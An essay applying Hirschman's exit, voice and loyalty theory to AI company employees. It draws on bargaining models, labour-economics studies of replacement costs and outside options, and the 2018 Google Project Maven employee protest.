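# Exit, voice and loyalty among employees of AI companies

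## Exit, voice and loyalty: Hirschman's theory applied to employees

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty: Responses to Decline in Firms, Organizations, and States* (1970), the economist Albert O. Hirschman (1915–2012) set out a theory of how people respond when an organisation they depend on goes wrong. People who dislike what the organisation is doing can leave it, which he called exit, or try to change it, which he called voice. Their attachment to the organisation, which he called loyalty, affects which they choose.

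Hirschman wrote mostly about customers, party members and citizens, but other scholars soon extended his theory to employees. Staff at AI companies are an interesting case because many could find another job quickly, and many have objected to their employer's conduct for reasons that had little to do with their own pay. In 2018, for example, several thousand Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, and a few resigned. Google then decided not to renew the contract. Hirschman's theory can be used to examine what part, if any, the letter (voice) and the resignations (exit) each played in that decision, and whether either would have worked alone.

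### The Nigerian railways

Hirschman's theory grew out of a visit to Nigeria in the mid-1960s, when he was touring development projects that the World Bank had financed. He found the state railway losing freight to trucks, even the freight that should suit a railway best, such as peanuts travelling some 800 miles from the north to the ports. The railway's service stayed bad for years, although an economist would expect such competition to force it to improve.

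Hirschman argued that the trucks had made the railway worse by drawing away the customers who would have fought to improve it. The railway's managers could count on the national treasury to cover their losses, so a departing customer did them little harm. An angry customer with no alternative might have done them more harm by complaining to politicians and newspapers until somebody reformed the management. But a shipper who could hire a truck had no reason to "raise hell", as Hirschman put it, about the trains.

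Hirschman saw the same pattern in state schools that compete with private ones. The parents who care most about education notice a decline first and, if they can afford the fees, are the first to move their children. The school then loses the parents best able to explain what has gone wrong. He thought this was peculiar to declines in quality, where the first customers to leave may be those who valued the product most, whereas a price rise usually drives away those who valued it least.

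The same could happen with employees. If a company's safety work deteriorates, the people most likely to notice are those doing it, and they may also have the best offers elsewhere. Once they leave, fewer people remain inside to object to the next decline. But the railway example depends on the treasury's guaranteed subsidy. If lost freight had threatened the managers' own jobs, exit alone might have been enough, and a company that cannot easily replace its staff is much more vulnerable to exit than a subsidized railway.

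### Two opposite effects of easy exit

For an employee, exit means leaving the organisation, by resigning or by moving to a competitor. Voice is any attempt to change the organisation's conduct instead of leaving. Hirschman included everything "from faint grumbling to violent protest", which at a company can mean a private objection to a manager, a petition, a union or a strike. Exit is quick and needs nobody's cooperation, but management learns little from it except that someone was unhappy. Voice takes effort and may annoy people, but management also hears the employee's reasons.

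Hirschman accepted that easy exit makes voice both more effective and less likely, and this is the central difficulty of his theory. A manager has more reason to listen to an employee who might leave. But an employee who can leave easily has less need to argue, and easy exit also removes the people who would have argued best.

Researchers have since turned these into rival predictions. In *Testing Hirschman's exit, voice, and loyalty model*, a study of public health services, James and John (2021) contrast two hypotheses. Under the "available alternatives" hypothesis, people with more exit options use voice less. Under the "effective voice" hypothesis, people with no choice speak up less, presumably because complaining looks pointless when the provider knows they are stuck.

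Historical cases suggest that exit can either weaken voice or strengthen it. Hirschman's 1974 article *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty: Further Reflections*, which revisits the book, cites a study of rural Italy in the decade before the First World War. Provinces with low emigration had high labour militancy and a high socialist vote, while provinces with high emigration had little of either. This looks like exit weakening voice, but the study attributed the difference to land tenure and the organisation of farming, so emigration may not have been the cause. In East Germany in 1989, the growing flight of citizens to the West prompted those who wanted to stay to protest in the streets. Hirschman conceded in a 1993 essay that exit and voice had worked together there.

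Hirschman also noticed that exit can fail even when many people use it. If several firms are equally unsatisfactory, their dissatisfied customers may move among them, and each firm gains customers as fast as it loses them. No firm then learns that anything is wrong. Something similar could happen among AI companies if researchers unhappy with safety at one laboratory swapped places with researchers unhappy with safety at another.

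### Which grievances produce voice

In the book, Hirschman had treated voice as a burden that people accepted only when leaving was unattractive. By 1974 he thought he had been too timid. The American protests of 1970, after the invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University, had reminded him that people sometimes want to take part in a protest for its own sake.

Hirschman's explanation starts from the free-rider problem. If a protest succeeds, everyone who wanted the new policy gets it, including those who stayed at home, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. Hirschman argued that caring about a public cause can cancel this temptation, because working for the cause is the nearest available substitute for achieving it, and the effort stops feeling like a burden. He admitted that the taste for this kind of activity is unstable and comes in sudden bursts, which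 may help explain why a petition gathers thousands of signatures one year and far fewer the next.

Hirschman concluded that voice should be most common where the public interest is at stake. Customers will switch brands if they dislike the taste of a food, but they will complain if they learn that it is a health hazard. He used shareholders as a real example. The rule on Wall Street had long been to sell your shares if you disliked the management. But when the complaint was about pollution or racial discrimination, large investors such as universities mostly kept their shares and pressed the company to change. On this reasoning, an AI engineer who thinks the pay is poor will look for another job, while one who objects to a weapons contract is more likely to organise a petition.

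The 1974 article adds that voice matters more when neither side knows how to provide what people want, a condition that fits AI companies rather well. Hirschman's example was day care for small children. Demand for it had grown faster than knowledge of how to provide it well, so providers needed detailed criticism and learned almost nothing when parents left without saying why. Nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI system reliably safe, and a researcher who resigns without explanation deprives the company of information it could have used.

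### How loyalty works

Loyalty here means attachment to an organisation that makes a member slower to leave than pay and conditions alone would predict. Hirschman valued it mainly because it delays exit. Exit is usually easier than voice, which takes time to organise and to have any effect. If everyone left at the first disappointment, nobody would stay long enough to find out whether complaint could work. Loyalty keeps some of the most concerned members in place for a while, and their concern leads them to look for ways to gain influence.

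Hirschman therefore concluded that loyalty does the most good where it seems least rational. If an organisation is much better than its rivals, its members will stay anyway. Loyalty makes a difference when members can easily move to a nearly identical organisation, because their current one then risks losing its critics all at once.

Hirschman also thought that loyal members make the most serious threats to leave. A person with no attachment leaves quietly when something better turns up, without bothering to threaten. Loyal members try everything else first, so management can take their warning as a sign that things have become bad. But managers can ignore threats from someone they are sure will never leave, so an employee can be too loyal to have any leverage over management's decisions.

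Hirschman knew that loyalty could also suppress both exit and voice. Some loyal members do not notice the decline, so they feel no discontent and have nothing to voice.

Some members have to endure a lot to join an organisation. Hirschman drew on a 1959 experiment by the psychologists Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills, in which women who went through an embarrassing initiation to join a deliberately dull discussion group rated it more highly than women who had joined easily. People do not like to think that they suffered for nothing. Hirschman expected such members to defend the organisation for longer than others would and then, once they could no longer deny its decline, to fight unusually hard to reverse it, because that would also justify what they went through. If he was right, people who have gone through a very selective hiring process might be slow to criticise their employer but unusually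 forceful once they do.

Other members see the problem but keep it to themselves because they do not want to harm the organisation in public. Employees have a particular reason to stay quiet. A firm may try to win back a customer who complains, but a manager may treat an employee who complains as disloyal, and the manager has power over that person's work and career. An employee who wants to be a good colleague can therefore decide to say nothing.

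### Loyalty as silence

Psychologists studying workplaces went further and made silence part of the definition of loyalty. Caryl Rusbult had studied how people react to trouble in romantic relationships, and in the 1980s she, the management scholar Dan Farrell and several co-authors applied the same scheme to unhappy employees. The scheme sorts responses by whether they are active or passive, and constructive or destructive. Exit is active and destructive, while voice is active and constructive. Loyalty is passive and constructive, meaning that the employee waits and hopes things will improve. The researchers added neglect to Hirschman's three responses, to describe employees who stay but arrive late and stop trying.

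Hirschman uses "loyalty" to mean an attitude that helps explain why someone speaks up, while Rusbult and Farrell use it to mean something people do instead of speaking up. If a researcher has defined loyalty as quiet waiting, a finding that "loyal" employees are quiet is therefore not evidence against Hirschman. Here, "loyalty" has Hirschman's meaning, and silence is one of its possible results.

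The political scientists Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) offer a bleaker reading in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*. They treat loyalty as what remains when people can neither leave nor influence anything. They describe loyal members as "simply powerless to do otherwise" and treat neglect as a form of exit. Calm at a company is therefore hard to interpret, because from outside, contented staff look the same as staff who hope for the best or have given up. *All powerful voice?*, an article on workplace research, recommends that studies of employee voice routinely measure exit, loyalty and neglect as well, since power affects all of them.

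### Barry and Dowding on the theory's weaknesses

The most thorough early critique came from the political philosopher Brian Barry (1974), who challenged the book's "internal logic" in *Review Article*. One of his main complaints was that exit and voice are not alternatives, because whether to stay or leave is one choice and whether to speak or keep quiet is another. A person can leave noisily, leave quietly, stay and protest, or stay and say nothing. Noisy departures are important enough among employees that a theory treating exit and voice as alternatives would miss a good deal.

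Barry also thought that Hirschman had paid too little attention to the problem of collective action. An employee's resignation takes effect whatever anyone else does, but one signature on a petition achieves very little and carries some risk, so the theory needs to explain why enough people would sign. Hirschman's 1974 remarks about the pleasures of taking part provide a partial explanation, although they do not specify when people will feel that pleasure. Barry suspected that loyalty was a label for whatever kept people in place when the rest of the theory predicted that they would leave. That objection seems to apply to any account that infers loyalty only from the fact that someone stayed.

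In *Exit, voice and loyalty: Analytic and empirical developments*, Dowding, John and colleagues (2000) reviewed the research that Hirschman's book had inspired and found the results "somewhat disappointing" given how perceptive the original idea was. They thought the scheme was more complicated than it looked, and recommended separating the different kinds of exit and voice, and the different foundations of loyalty, so that researchers could derive falsifiable predictions.

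*The Three Exit, Three Voice and Loyalty Framework*, by Dowding and John, divides exit from local public services into moving house, switching to a private provider and switching to another public one. It divides voice into private complaint, voting and collective action. Most of the careful tests of Hirschman's theory have studied people who use schools, clinics and council services. These people do not depend on the provider for their income, so the results apply only loosely to employees.

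Employees who exit strengthen a competitor if they move to a rival company, but not if they leave the industry. Voice can be a private objection, which can succeed without embarrassing anyone, or a public petition, which works partly through embarrassment. If "exit" and "voice" cover all of these cases, almost any outcome will fit the theory.

### Staying because things are getting worse

Hirschman pointed out that nobody can fully exit from what he called public goods and public evils, the effects an organisation has on people outside it. A customer who gives up a bad brand of toothpaste is no longer affected by it, but a parent who takes a child out of a failing state school still has to live in a town full of that school's former pupils. A member who leaves an organisation can stop helping to produce the harm but is still exposed to it.

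In this case, a member thinking of leaving has to consider what the organisation will do afterwards, because its conduct will still matter to them. If they think their presence restrains it, even slightly, leaving could make their own situation worse. The greater the harm, the more valuable that restraint seems. Hirschman saw that someone reasoning this way will find it harder to leave as the organisation gets worse, and will grow more convinced that they must stay to prevent the worst.

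An employee who believes their company may build an AI system dangerous to everyone is in this position, because resigning would not make them any safer. If they expect a less careful person to replace them, they may conclude that the company needs them more as it becomes more reckless.

Hirschman thought the argument that an organisation's deterioration is a reason to stay was usually an excuse for keeping a comfortable job. But he was writing about governments with nuclear weapons, and he granted that in a catastrophic crisis it might matter a great deal that a few sensible officials had stayed close to power. If every deterioration is a further reason to stay, nothing the organisation does can ever be a reason to leave. The argument also assumes that the person who stays has some influence, and people easily believe this about themselves.

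Hirschman's main example was the American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but did not resign over it. He relied on a 1968 article by James C. Thomson Jr., a former White House official, about how President Johnson's administration had handled its doubters. When George Ball, the under-secretary of state, began to argue against escalation, his colleagues encouraged him to act as their devil's advocate. Johnson would greet his aide Bill Moyers at meetings as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

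The arrangement suited both sides because the dissenter could feel that he had done his duty and the others could feel that they had heard the opposing case. But Hirschman argued that the dissenter lost nearly all his power. The others could discount what he said because they knew it in advance, and by agreeing to stay on the team he had given up his strongest weapon, the threat to resign in protest. They let him speak as often as he liked because they expected no consequences.

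Employees can have more voice without having more influence, although the two are usually assumed to go together. Staff may have very little leverage even at a company with open forums and leaders who listen politely to criticism. Judging their leverage would require comparing what management decided after the criticism with what it would have decided without it.

Hirschman believed that resignation had fallen into "excessive disuse" in American government, and in 1974 he thought the intervening years had mostly confirmed this, despite "a few interesting exits". He was waiting for results from Thomas Franck and Edward Weisband, who were compiling resignations from the cabinet and other top posts in the United States and Britain since 1900. They wanted to know whether officials had explained why they left or said nothing, and whether those who spoke out found it harder to return to office.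 Their 1975 book, *Resignation in Protest*, reported that the great majority of the Americans had left quietly.

### Freeman and Medoff on unions

The economists Richard Freeman and James Medoff brought voice into labour economics, most fully in their book *What Do Unions Do?* (1984). Economists had generally seen a union as a monopoly that raises its members' wages by controlling the supply of labour. Freeman and Medoff accepted that unions do this, but argued that a union is also a channel for voice, and that without a union most employees can express discontent only by quitting.

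They gave two reasons why voice at work usually has to be collective. The first is that many working conditions, such as ventilation, safety rules or the speed of a production line, are the same for everyone, so an employee who fights for an improvement bears the whole burden and shares the benefit with people who did nothing. The second is that employees fear retaliation. The employer can dismiss or sideline a person who complains, so those who cannot easily leave, and would lose most from dismissal, keep their opinions to themselves. A union spreads the burden across its members and gives them some protection against retaliation.

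If having a voice at work makes people less likely to leave, unionised workers should quit less often than non-union workers on similar pay. Freeman and Medoff found this pattern in American survey data, where union members also stayed longer in their jobs. They attributed much of the difference to grievance procedures and similar arrangements. The evidence suggests that voice reduces quitting but does not isolate its effect, because unions also win pensions and seniority rights, which give workers a reason to stay even if they never file a grievance. Union members also reported lower job satisfaction than other workers, even though they quit less. Freeman and Medoff interpreted this as a sign that unions encourage people to air complaints that they would otherwise have kept quiet about or resigned over.

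They also argued that a union changes which employees a firm listens to. When employees can only leave, the firm pays attention to those who are close to leaving, who are typically young and mobile, and it can neglect those who are unlikely to move. A union has to win votes, so it represents the average member. At an AI company these could be very different people. A few researchers with offers from every competitor may get what they ask for in a private conversation, on matters that concern them, while several thousand colleagues who share an objection to a military contract can't negotiate individually and can only act together.

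## When a threat to leave works: outside options, firm-specific skills and bargaining

Whether a company gives in to one researcher with rival offers, or to several thousand employees acting together, depends partly on what each side would do if the other refused. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* models this as a game between a government and a citizen it has harmed. The same moves can describe a company and an employee who objects to something the company has done.

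### The exit, voice and loyalty game

Before the game begins, the company has taken away something the employee valued, for instance by signing a contract that she thinks is wrong. Clark, Golder and Golder set the value of this benefit at 1. The employee moves first and can leave, stay and accept the change, or object. Objecting reduces her payoff by c, which represents the effort and risk involved. If she objects, the company can either reverse its decision or ignore her. If it ignores her, she decides whether to leave or stay, and the game ends.

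Accepting the change is worth 0 to the employee, leaving is worth E, and winning is worth 1 minus the cost of objecting. The company gets 1 for keeping what it took and L for keeping the employee.

We solve such a game by starting from the last move. An employee whom the company has ignored will leave only if E is greater than 0. If she would stay, the company does better by ignoring her, because it keeps both the benefit and the employee. If she would leave, the company must choose between the benefit, worth 1, and the employee, worth L, so it gives way only if L is greater than 1. She therefore gets nothing if she would stay, however much the company needs her, or if the company values her less than the benefit.

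Hirschman wrote that people often decide whether to leave based on how well they think voice might work. Clark, Golder and Golder think he had this backwards, because in their game-theoretic model voice works only if the person would leave when refused. They also find that a very good outside offer can prevent voice. If leaving is worth more to an employee than winning the argument, she leaves without objecting, even though the company might have given way.

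In a longer version of the game, the company first decides whether to take the benefit. If it needs the employee and knows that she would leave, it never signs the contract, and she gets her way without saying anything. This makes the theory hard to test, because the most powerful employees may never appear in a public dispute, and a list of petitions and protests would leave out their successes.

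Open disputes happen in this model because someone lacks information. Employees may object because they overestimate how much the company needs them. Managers may not know which employees would really leave, so they may give way even to people who would have stayed. Clark, Golder and Golder conclude that uncertainty tends to help the weaker side, and that people who would be worse off if they left should be careful not to reveal it.

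### Two conditions

The game's result translates into two conditions that an employee's threat to leave has to meet. The threat is credible, meaning that she would prefer to carry it out if refused, when:

moral cost of staying > loss of pay + exit cost + loyalty

The moral cost of staying is the amount of money an employee would give up to avoid taking part in something she thinks wrong. The loss of pay is her present pay minus what she would earn in her outside option, the best position she could take up on leaving, so it is negative if a rival would pay her more. Exit cost covers the other things she would give up, such as unvested shares and colleagues. Loyalty, like the moral cost, is expressed as a sum of money.

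A credible threat is effective when:

expected replacement cost > concession cost

The replacement cost is what the employer loses when an employee leaves, including hiring, training and delay. It is "expected" because managers have to allow for the chance that she is bluffing. The concession cost is what the employer loses by granting her demand, which may include encouraging other employees to make demands.

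The second condition assumes that the concession would keep her. If she would leave for better pay anyway, managers gain nothing by cancelling the contract.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher earns $500,000 a year and objects to a contract that would bring her company a profit of $30 million. She would give up as much as $400,000 to avoid being part of it. Moving to a rival would cost her $100,000 in pay and $200,000 in unvested shares, and she values her loyalty to the company at another $50,000. Leaving would therefore cost her $350,000, less than the $400,000 she would give up, so her threat to leave is credible. But replacing her would cost the company only $1.5 million, far less than the profit from the contract, so managers will let her go even if they believe her.

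Now suppose fifty researchers in the same position say they will leave together. Replacing all of them would cost $75 million, so managers who believe them will cancel the contract. Managers who expect only half to go will still cancel it, because losing twenty-five people would cost $37.5 million. The break-even point is twenty departures, so managers who expect only fifteen, at a cost of $22.5 million, will keep the contract.

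Finally, suppose the contract is worth a hundred times more, or $3 billion. The same fifty people object just as strongly and would still leave, but replacing them would cost only 2.5% of what the company would lose by cancelling. They no longer have leverage, because more than 2,000 such researchers would have to leave to make cancelling worthwhile.

The numbers and the simplification are illustrative. Few people could put a dollar value on their moral objections to the nearest $50,000, and managers care about things that the two conditions leave out, including their own opinion of the contract. The example also assumes that losing fifty people costs fifty times as much as losing one, which is probably wrong.

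### General and firm-specific skills

Replacement cost and outside options both depend on what an employee knows. In the early 1960s the economist Gary Becker distinguished general human capital, skill worth about the same to many employers, from firm-specific human capital, skill and knowledge worth more at the present employer than anywhere else. At an AI company, knowing how to train large neural networks is mostly general human capital, while knowing the quirks of the company's own software and whom to ask when it breaks is mostly firm-specific.

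Becker used the distinction to explain who pays for training. An employer has little reason to pay for general skills, because the trained worker can demand their full market value or take them to a competitor. With specific skills, either side would lose its investment if the other ended the employment, so Becker expected employer and worker to share the cost and the return.

Firm-specific skills can both strengthen and weaken a threat to leave. They make an employee more expensive to replace, because nobody outside the company has them, but they also worsen the employee's outside option, because a rival will not pay for them. An engineer who has spent six years on one company's internal systems may be very hard to replace and yet unable to leave without a large pay cut. Someone with widely useful skills can leave easily, but if those skills are also common, the company can easily hire a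 replacement.

Employees have the most bargaining power when they have a skill that several employers want and few people have. Knowledge of a company's unpublished research is harder to classify. It is firm-specific in that only insiders have it, but a direct competitor might value it highly. Contracts and trade-secret law, however, limit what someone can take to a new job.

### How much does it cost to replace someone?

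Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, estimated replacement costs by studying small German firms after the unexpected deaths of about 34,000 workers. They used deaths because people may resign when a firm is already in trouble, which makes ordinary resignations a poor guide. They excluded anyone who had been in hospital or off sick for a long time in the five years before they died, and compared the firms with similar ones where no worker had died unexpectedly.

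When an employee died, the remaining workers' earnings rose by about 0.6% in the following year, and they became more likely to stay. Their pay would not have changed if firms could replace people without difficulty. Over five years, the extra earnings of all the remaining workers at a firm totalled about €4,241 on average. The gains went mainly to people in the same occupation as the person who had died, which suggests that firms were paying to keep the people who could do similar work.

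Jäger and colleagues used these changes and a model of how firms set pay to estimate that replacing a worker cost between 65% and 278% of that worker's annual salary. Surveys of hiring and training costs usually give about one month's pay. The new estimates are larger partly because they include the costs of retaining colleagues and of losing someone unusually well suited to the job. Replacement costs were higher where few people in the outside labour market had the relevant skill.

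The example's invented replacement cost of three years' pay is slightly above the top of this range. But the German firms had fewer than thirty employees, and average earnings were around €27,000, so the percentages may be quite different at an AI company.

In *Who Profits from Patents?*, Kline, Petkova and colleagues (2019) studied American firms whose work was closer to research. They used tax records to compare firms whose first patent application was initially allowed with firms whose first application was initially rejected. The two groups had been developing similarly before the decision, so later differences were probably due to the patent.

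A patent in the most valuable fifth raised a firm's surplus, roughly its profits plus its wage bill, by about $12,400 per employee per year. Average earnings rose by about $3,700, so workers received roughly 30 cents of each extra dollar. The figure was about 61 cents for people who had been at the firm since the year of the patent application, and starting pay for new hires did not rise detectably.

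Kline and colleagues conclude that firms shared the gains with the workers who were most costly to replace. They estimate that replacing one of them cost about as much as a new hire earned in a year. Even when they excluded everyone ever named as an inventor on a patent application, longer-serving staff still received about 48 cents of each dollar of the gains. The median firm in the sample had seventeen workers, and losing one person presumably matters less at a company with thousands.

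### Nash's formula and the outside option

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for how two people might divide the gains from an agreement. He showed that a few reasonable requirements, such as leaving no available gains unclaimed, lead to the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. Applied to pay, with an allowance for unequal bargaining power, the rule is:

w = o + β(V − o − f)

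Here w is the worker's pay, V is the value she and the firm produce together, o is what she would get elsewhere, and f is what the firm would get without her. The amount in brackets is the surplus from continuing to work together. The worker gets her outside option plus a share β of that surplus, where β is between 0 and 1. In Nash's original version the two sides divide the surplus equally, so β is one half.

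Suppose a researcher produces $1 million of value, could earn $600,000 elsewhere, and the firm would get nothing if she left. The surplus from her staying is $400,000, and with an equal split she earns $800,000. If her outside offer rises to $700,000, her pay rises to $850,000. If the offer stays at $600,000 but the firm can find a replacement who would leave it with $200,000 after all costs, her pay falls to $700,000. In this model, her pay rises whenever her outside option improves or she becomes harder to replace.

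A common objection is that an outside option should matter only when it beats the present job. Muthoo (2009), in *Outside Options*, gives the example of an economist negotiating pay with one university while holding a fixed offer from another. She can receive the other university's salary only by breaking off the talks and going there. If that offer is worse than the deal she expects from the talks, both sides know she won't accept it.

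*Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, by Abreu and Manea, examines this idea through a seller who can trade with one of two buyers. If one buyer values the goods at h and the other at a lower amount l, the principle predicts that patient bargainers will settle on a price of h/2 or l, whichever is larger. A researcher who produces $1 million would then earn $500,000 if she had a rival offer of $400,000, the same as with no offer, and $600,000 if the rival offer was $600,000. Under Nash's formula, she would earn $700,000 with the first offer and $800,000 with the second. Abreu and Manea also show that the principle can fail even when both sides behave rationally, with prices well above the predicted one or costly delays.

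In a dispute over policy, the objection means that a threat to leave must be credible. An AI researcher may have five offers, but they give her no leverage if everyone knows she would rather stay, even with the disputed contract in place, than accept any of them.

### Do outside offers raise pay?

The effect of outside options is hard to measure because whatever makes a worker attractive to other employers usually makes her more productive in her present job too. Caldwell and Harmon (2019), in *Outside Options, Bargaining, and Wages*, got around this by using the fact that people hear about jobs from former colleagues. In Danish monthly pay records, they looked at what happened to a worker when her former colleagues' new employers began hiring. Two people in the same job could have different former colleagues and so hear about different openings.

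Ten additional positions at those firms raised the chance that a worker would change jobs that month by 15%, from a base of about 1%. They raised average earnings by only about $50 over the year, mainly because most people did not renegotiate. The effect on professionals' earnings was about twice as large as for technicians and nearly five times as large as for the least skilled group. People who stayed with their employer gained about a fifth as much as those who moved.

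In *Outside Options in the Labor Market*, Caldwell and Danieli (2022) measured German workers' options by how widely similar workers were spread across different kinds of jobs. They compared people in the same industry who lived in different regions, and used national trends in other industries to predict how options in each region would change. Having 10% more options raised wages by about 1.7%. They also cite research in which changes in the value of unemployment had no effect on wages. The outside option principle would predict this, since few people would leave a job for unemployment.

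*Bargaining and Inequality in the Labor Market* (Caldwell, Haegele and Heining, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on bargaining, from surveys of 772 German firms and nearly 10,000 full-time workers. More than 80% of the firms said they would raise the pay of an experienced employee who had an outside offer, even if the job stayed the same. The typical raise would be 6%, or 10% for a manager. Firms were most flexible about jobs they were struggling to fill.

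Of the workers who had received an outside offer in the previous six months, 9% left. Of those who stayed, 13% successfully renegotiated their pay. An outside offer was therefore more likely to lead to a raise than to a departure, although for most workers it led to neither.

Other evidence suggests that employers do not respond closely to each person's options. Roussille and Scuderi (2026) tested several theories of pay-setting in *Bidding for Talent*, using data from an American job-search platform for well-paid workers. They rejected the theories in which firms tailor offers to a candidate's alternatives, in favour of one in which firms pay everybody less than their full value by a similar proportion. This result concerns offers to new recruits, so it does not contradict the German finding that firms will pay more to stop someone leaving. But it suggests that even highly paid people may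 gain little from good alternatives until they use them.

Employers and workers are often badly informed about what other firms would pay. In the survey by Caldwell and colleagues, 69% of personnel managers said that decision-makers at their firm knew only general market pay, not what specific competitors paid. *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options*, another German study, found that workers whose pay would change by 10% if they took their outside option expected a change of only 1%. Some employees may therefore have a credible threat to leave without realising it, and others may bluff successfully because management cannot check.

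### Why threats work better together

The example of the fifty researchers shows one reason why a joint threat can be stronger than the sum of single ones. If the company can only keep or cancel the contract, managers can ignore each of fifty separate threats and concede nothing, but they will cancel the contract if the researchers make the same threats together.

Replacing people may also become more expensive as more of them leave. Jäger and colleagues estimate that the cost of hiring an additional worker increases with the firm's hiring rate. When one member of a team leaves, the others can do her work and train her successor, but nobody is left to do either if the whole team leaves. The effect should be much weaker when the same number of people leave different parts of a very large company.

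A threat to leave can also be more credible when colleagues would leave together. A person who resigns loses less if their colleagues come too. A team also has knowledge that is useful only to people who work together. For a member who leaves alone, this knowledge is firm-specific and mostly lost, but a group can take much of it to a new employer or use it to start a company.

Even so, each person is tempted to free-ride and let the others take the risk. In the example, an employee who sees that thirty colleagues have made a believable threat knows that the company will give way without her. If only five have, it will refuse even if she joins them. Her decision changes the result only when exactly twenty others have joined, but joining risks annoying her managers however many others have joined.

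The temptation to hold back is strongest before anyone has resigned. Once the company has refused, an employee whose threat was credible prefers to leave anyway, because leaving ends her part in something she thinks is wrong. The risky step for her is signing the threat. One solution is a conditional promise to leave only if a certain number of others do, so that nobody has to go first or alone.

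The company can counter this by making staying more attractive. Jäger and colleagues found that workers who lost a colleague in the same occupation went on to earn more, and a company that expects twenty resignations has a similar reason to offer the other thirty a raise. The raise gives anyone who was undecided more to lose by leaving.

Clark, Golder and Golder set this problem aside by assuming in their game that the group already acts as one. They point out that acting as one is still far from enough, because the other side may not need the group.

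### From pay to policy

All of these studies measure pay, and none tests influence over policy. Employers that respond to outside offers with raises might not change a policy for the same people. An employer can privately give one valuable person a raise without changing anyone else's pay, but cancelling a military contract affects the whole company. The raise might cost a few per cent of a salary, while cancelling the contract costs the same whether one employee asks or a thousand do.

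Employees who are hard to replace may also have already used much of their leverage to get better pay. Kline and colleagues estimate that long-serving staff receive about 73% of their replacement cost as extra pay. When they leave, the company has to replace them but saves the extra pay, so its net loss is only about 27% of the replacement cost. On that basis, losing the fifty researchers in the example would cost the company about $20 million instead of $75 million, so it would keep the $30 million contract. The estimate comes from a simple model of small firms, so the exact figure may not apply, but very high pay reduces what an employer loses when someone leaves.

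Managers can also answer a demand about policy with an offer of money. Each of the fifty researchers values leaving only $50,000 more than staying. A $60,000 bonus for staying would reverse that preference. It would cost $3 million in total, and the company would keep both the researchers and the contract. This works only on people who would accept money to put up with something they think is wrong. Those who would refuse any bonus are in a much stronger position, but managers may struggle to tell them from people holding out for a larger one.

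## Google and Project Maven, 2018

In the spring of 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to give up a military contract, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Within weeks employees at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce had written similar letters to their managers. Google's employees got something they wanted, but the threat of their leaving may not have been the reason.

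### A contract that Google kept quiet

Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in April 2017, used machine learning to label people, vehicles and buildings in drone footage so that military analysts could find targets faster. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, who wrote a history of the programme, says its chief, Colonel Drew Cukor, regarded Google as the world's "A team". He first wanted DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and then Google Brain, another Google research group, but could not get either. Google Cloud, which sells computing services to other organisations and was looking for customers, took the work.

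Google signed the Maven contract in September 2017 through an intermediary, ECS Federal, on terms that let Google block any press release. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) reports that Google's sales team said that month that the company would receive $15 million over 18 months, and that it expected spending to grow to $250 million a year. The team also described Maven as "directly related" to the Pentagon's plan to move its data to the cloud, apparently a reference to the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a contract worth $10 billion over ten years. Fei-Fei Li, the head scientist at Google Cloud, warned her colleagues that Maven would be "red meat to the media".

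A smaller dispute began inside the cloud division early in 2018. According to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018), a group of influential engineers refused to build an "air gap", a feature that keeps one customer's data on physically separate hardware. The feature would have helped Google win sensitive military work. Urs Hölzle, the company's top technical executive, heard their objections and postponed it, although another of Bloomberg's sources said only that the engineers got its scope reduced. Colleagues began calling the engineers the "Group of Nine".

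The air gap was not technically difficult, and Google could easily have given the job to other engineers. If managers had considered only the effort of finding nine other people for this one task, they would probably have refused. Presumably they also considered how the rest of the staff would react.

### The letter and the resignations

Most employees outside the cloud division did not know about Maven until February 2018, five months after Google had signed the contract. Tarnoff's *The Making of the Tech Worker Movement* describes how employees first raised their concerns through official channels and, when that achieved nothing, turned to the company's internal forums. Google had thousands of internal mailing lists, its own social network and a site for sharing memes. Finding others who agree is normally one of the main obstacles to collective voice, and these forums made it unusually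 easy.

The press revealed Google's role in Maven in March. An open letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, began to circulate that month. The signatories declared that "Google should not be in the business of war", and asked him to cancel the contract and adopt a policy against ever building warfare technology. Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* that the letter had more than 3,100 signatures by 4 April, including those of dozens of senior engineers. The total eventually passed 4,000, about 5% of Google's full-time staff.

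Management first defended the contract and encouraged discussion. Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, told staff it was worth "only" $9 million and hosted sessions with speakers for and against it. A spokesperson said the software flagged images for human review and was intended to save lives. For about two months, employees had ample opportunity to use voice but no visible influence, much like the Johnson administration officials Hirschman described.

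In May Gizmodo (2018) reported that about a dozen employees were resigning in protest. Many wrote down their reasons, and colleagues shared the accounts in an internal document, so these departures combined exit with voice, a combination that Brian Barry thought Hirschman's scheme had neglected. Some objected to military work of any kind, and others had lost confidence in how executives treated dissent. One was not satisfied with internal objections and said, "The strongest possible statement I could take against this was to leave." Another realised they could no longer honestly recommend Google to others.

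### What Google conceded

On 1 June 2018 Greene told the cloud division that Google would not seek another contract for Maven. The employees had asked for immediate cancellation, but The Intercept (2018) reported that work would continue until the contract ended in March 2019, and that Google had not promised to refuse other military AI contracts.

A week later Google published AI principles that listed seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of application it would not pursue. It ruled out, among others, weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google added that it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

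The pledge on weapons and surveillance in Google's AI principles was narrower than the ban on warfare technology that employees had demanded. The principles may not even have ruled out Maven, since Google had always maintained that its software only flagged images for people to review. But they gave employees a public text to hold the company to, at least until Google removed the pledge in February 2025.

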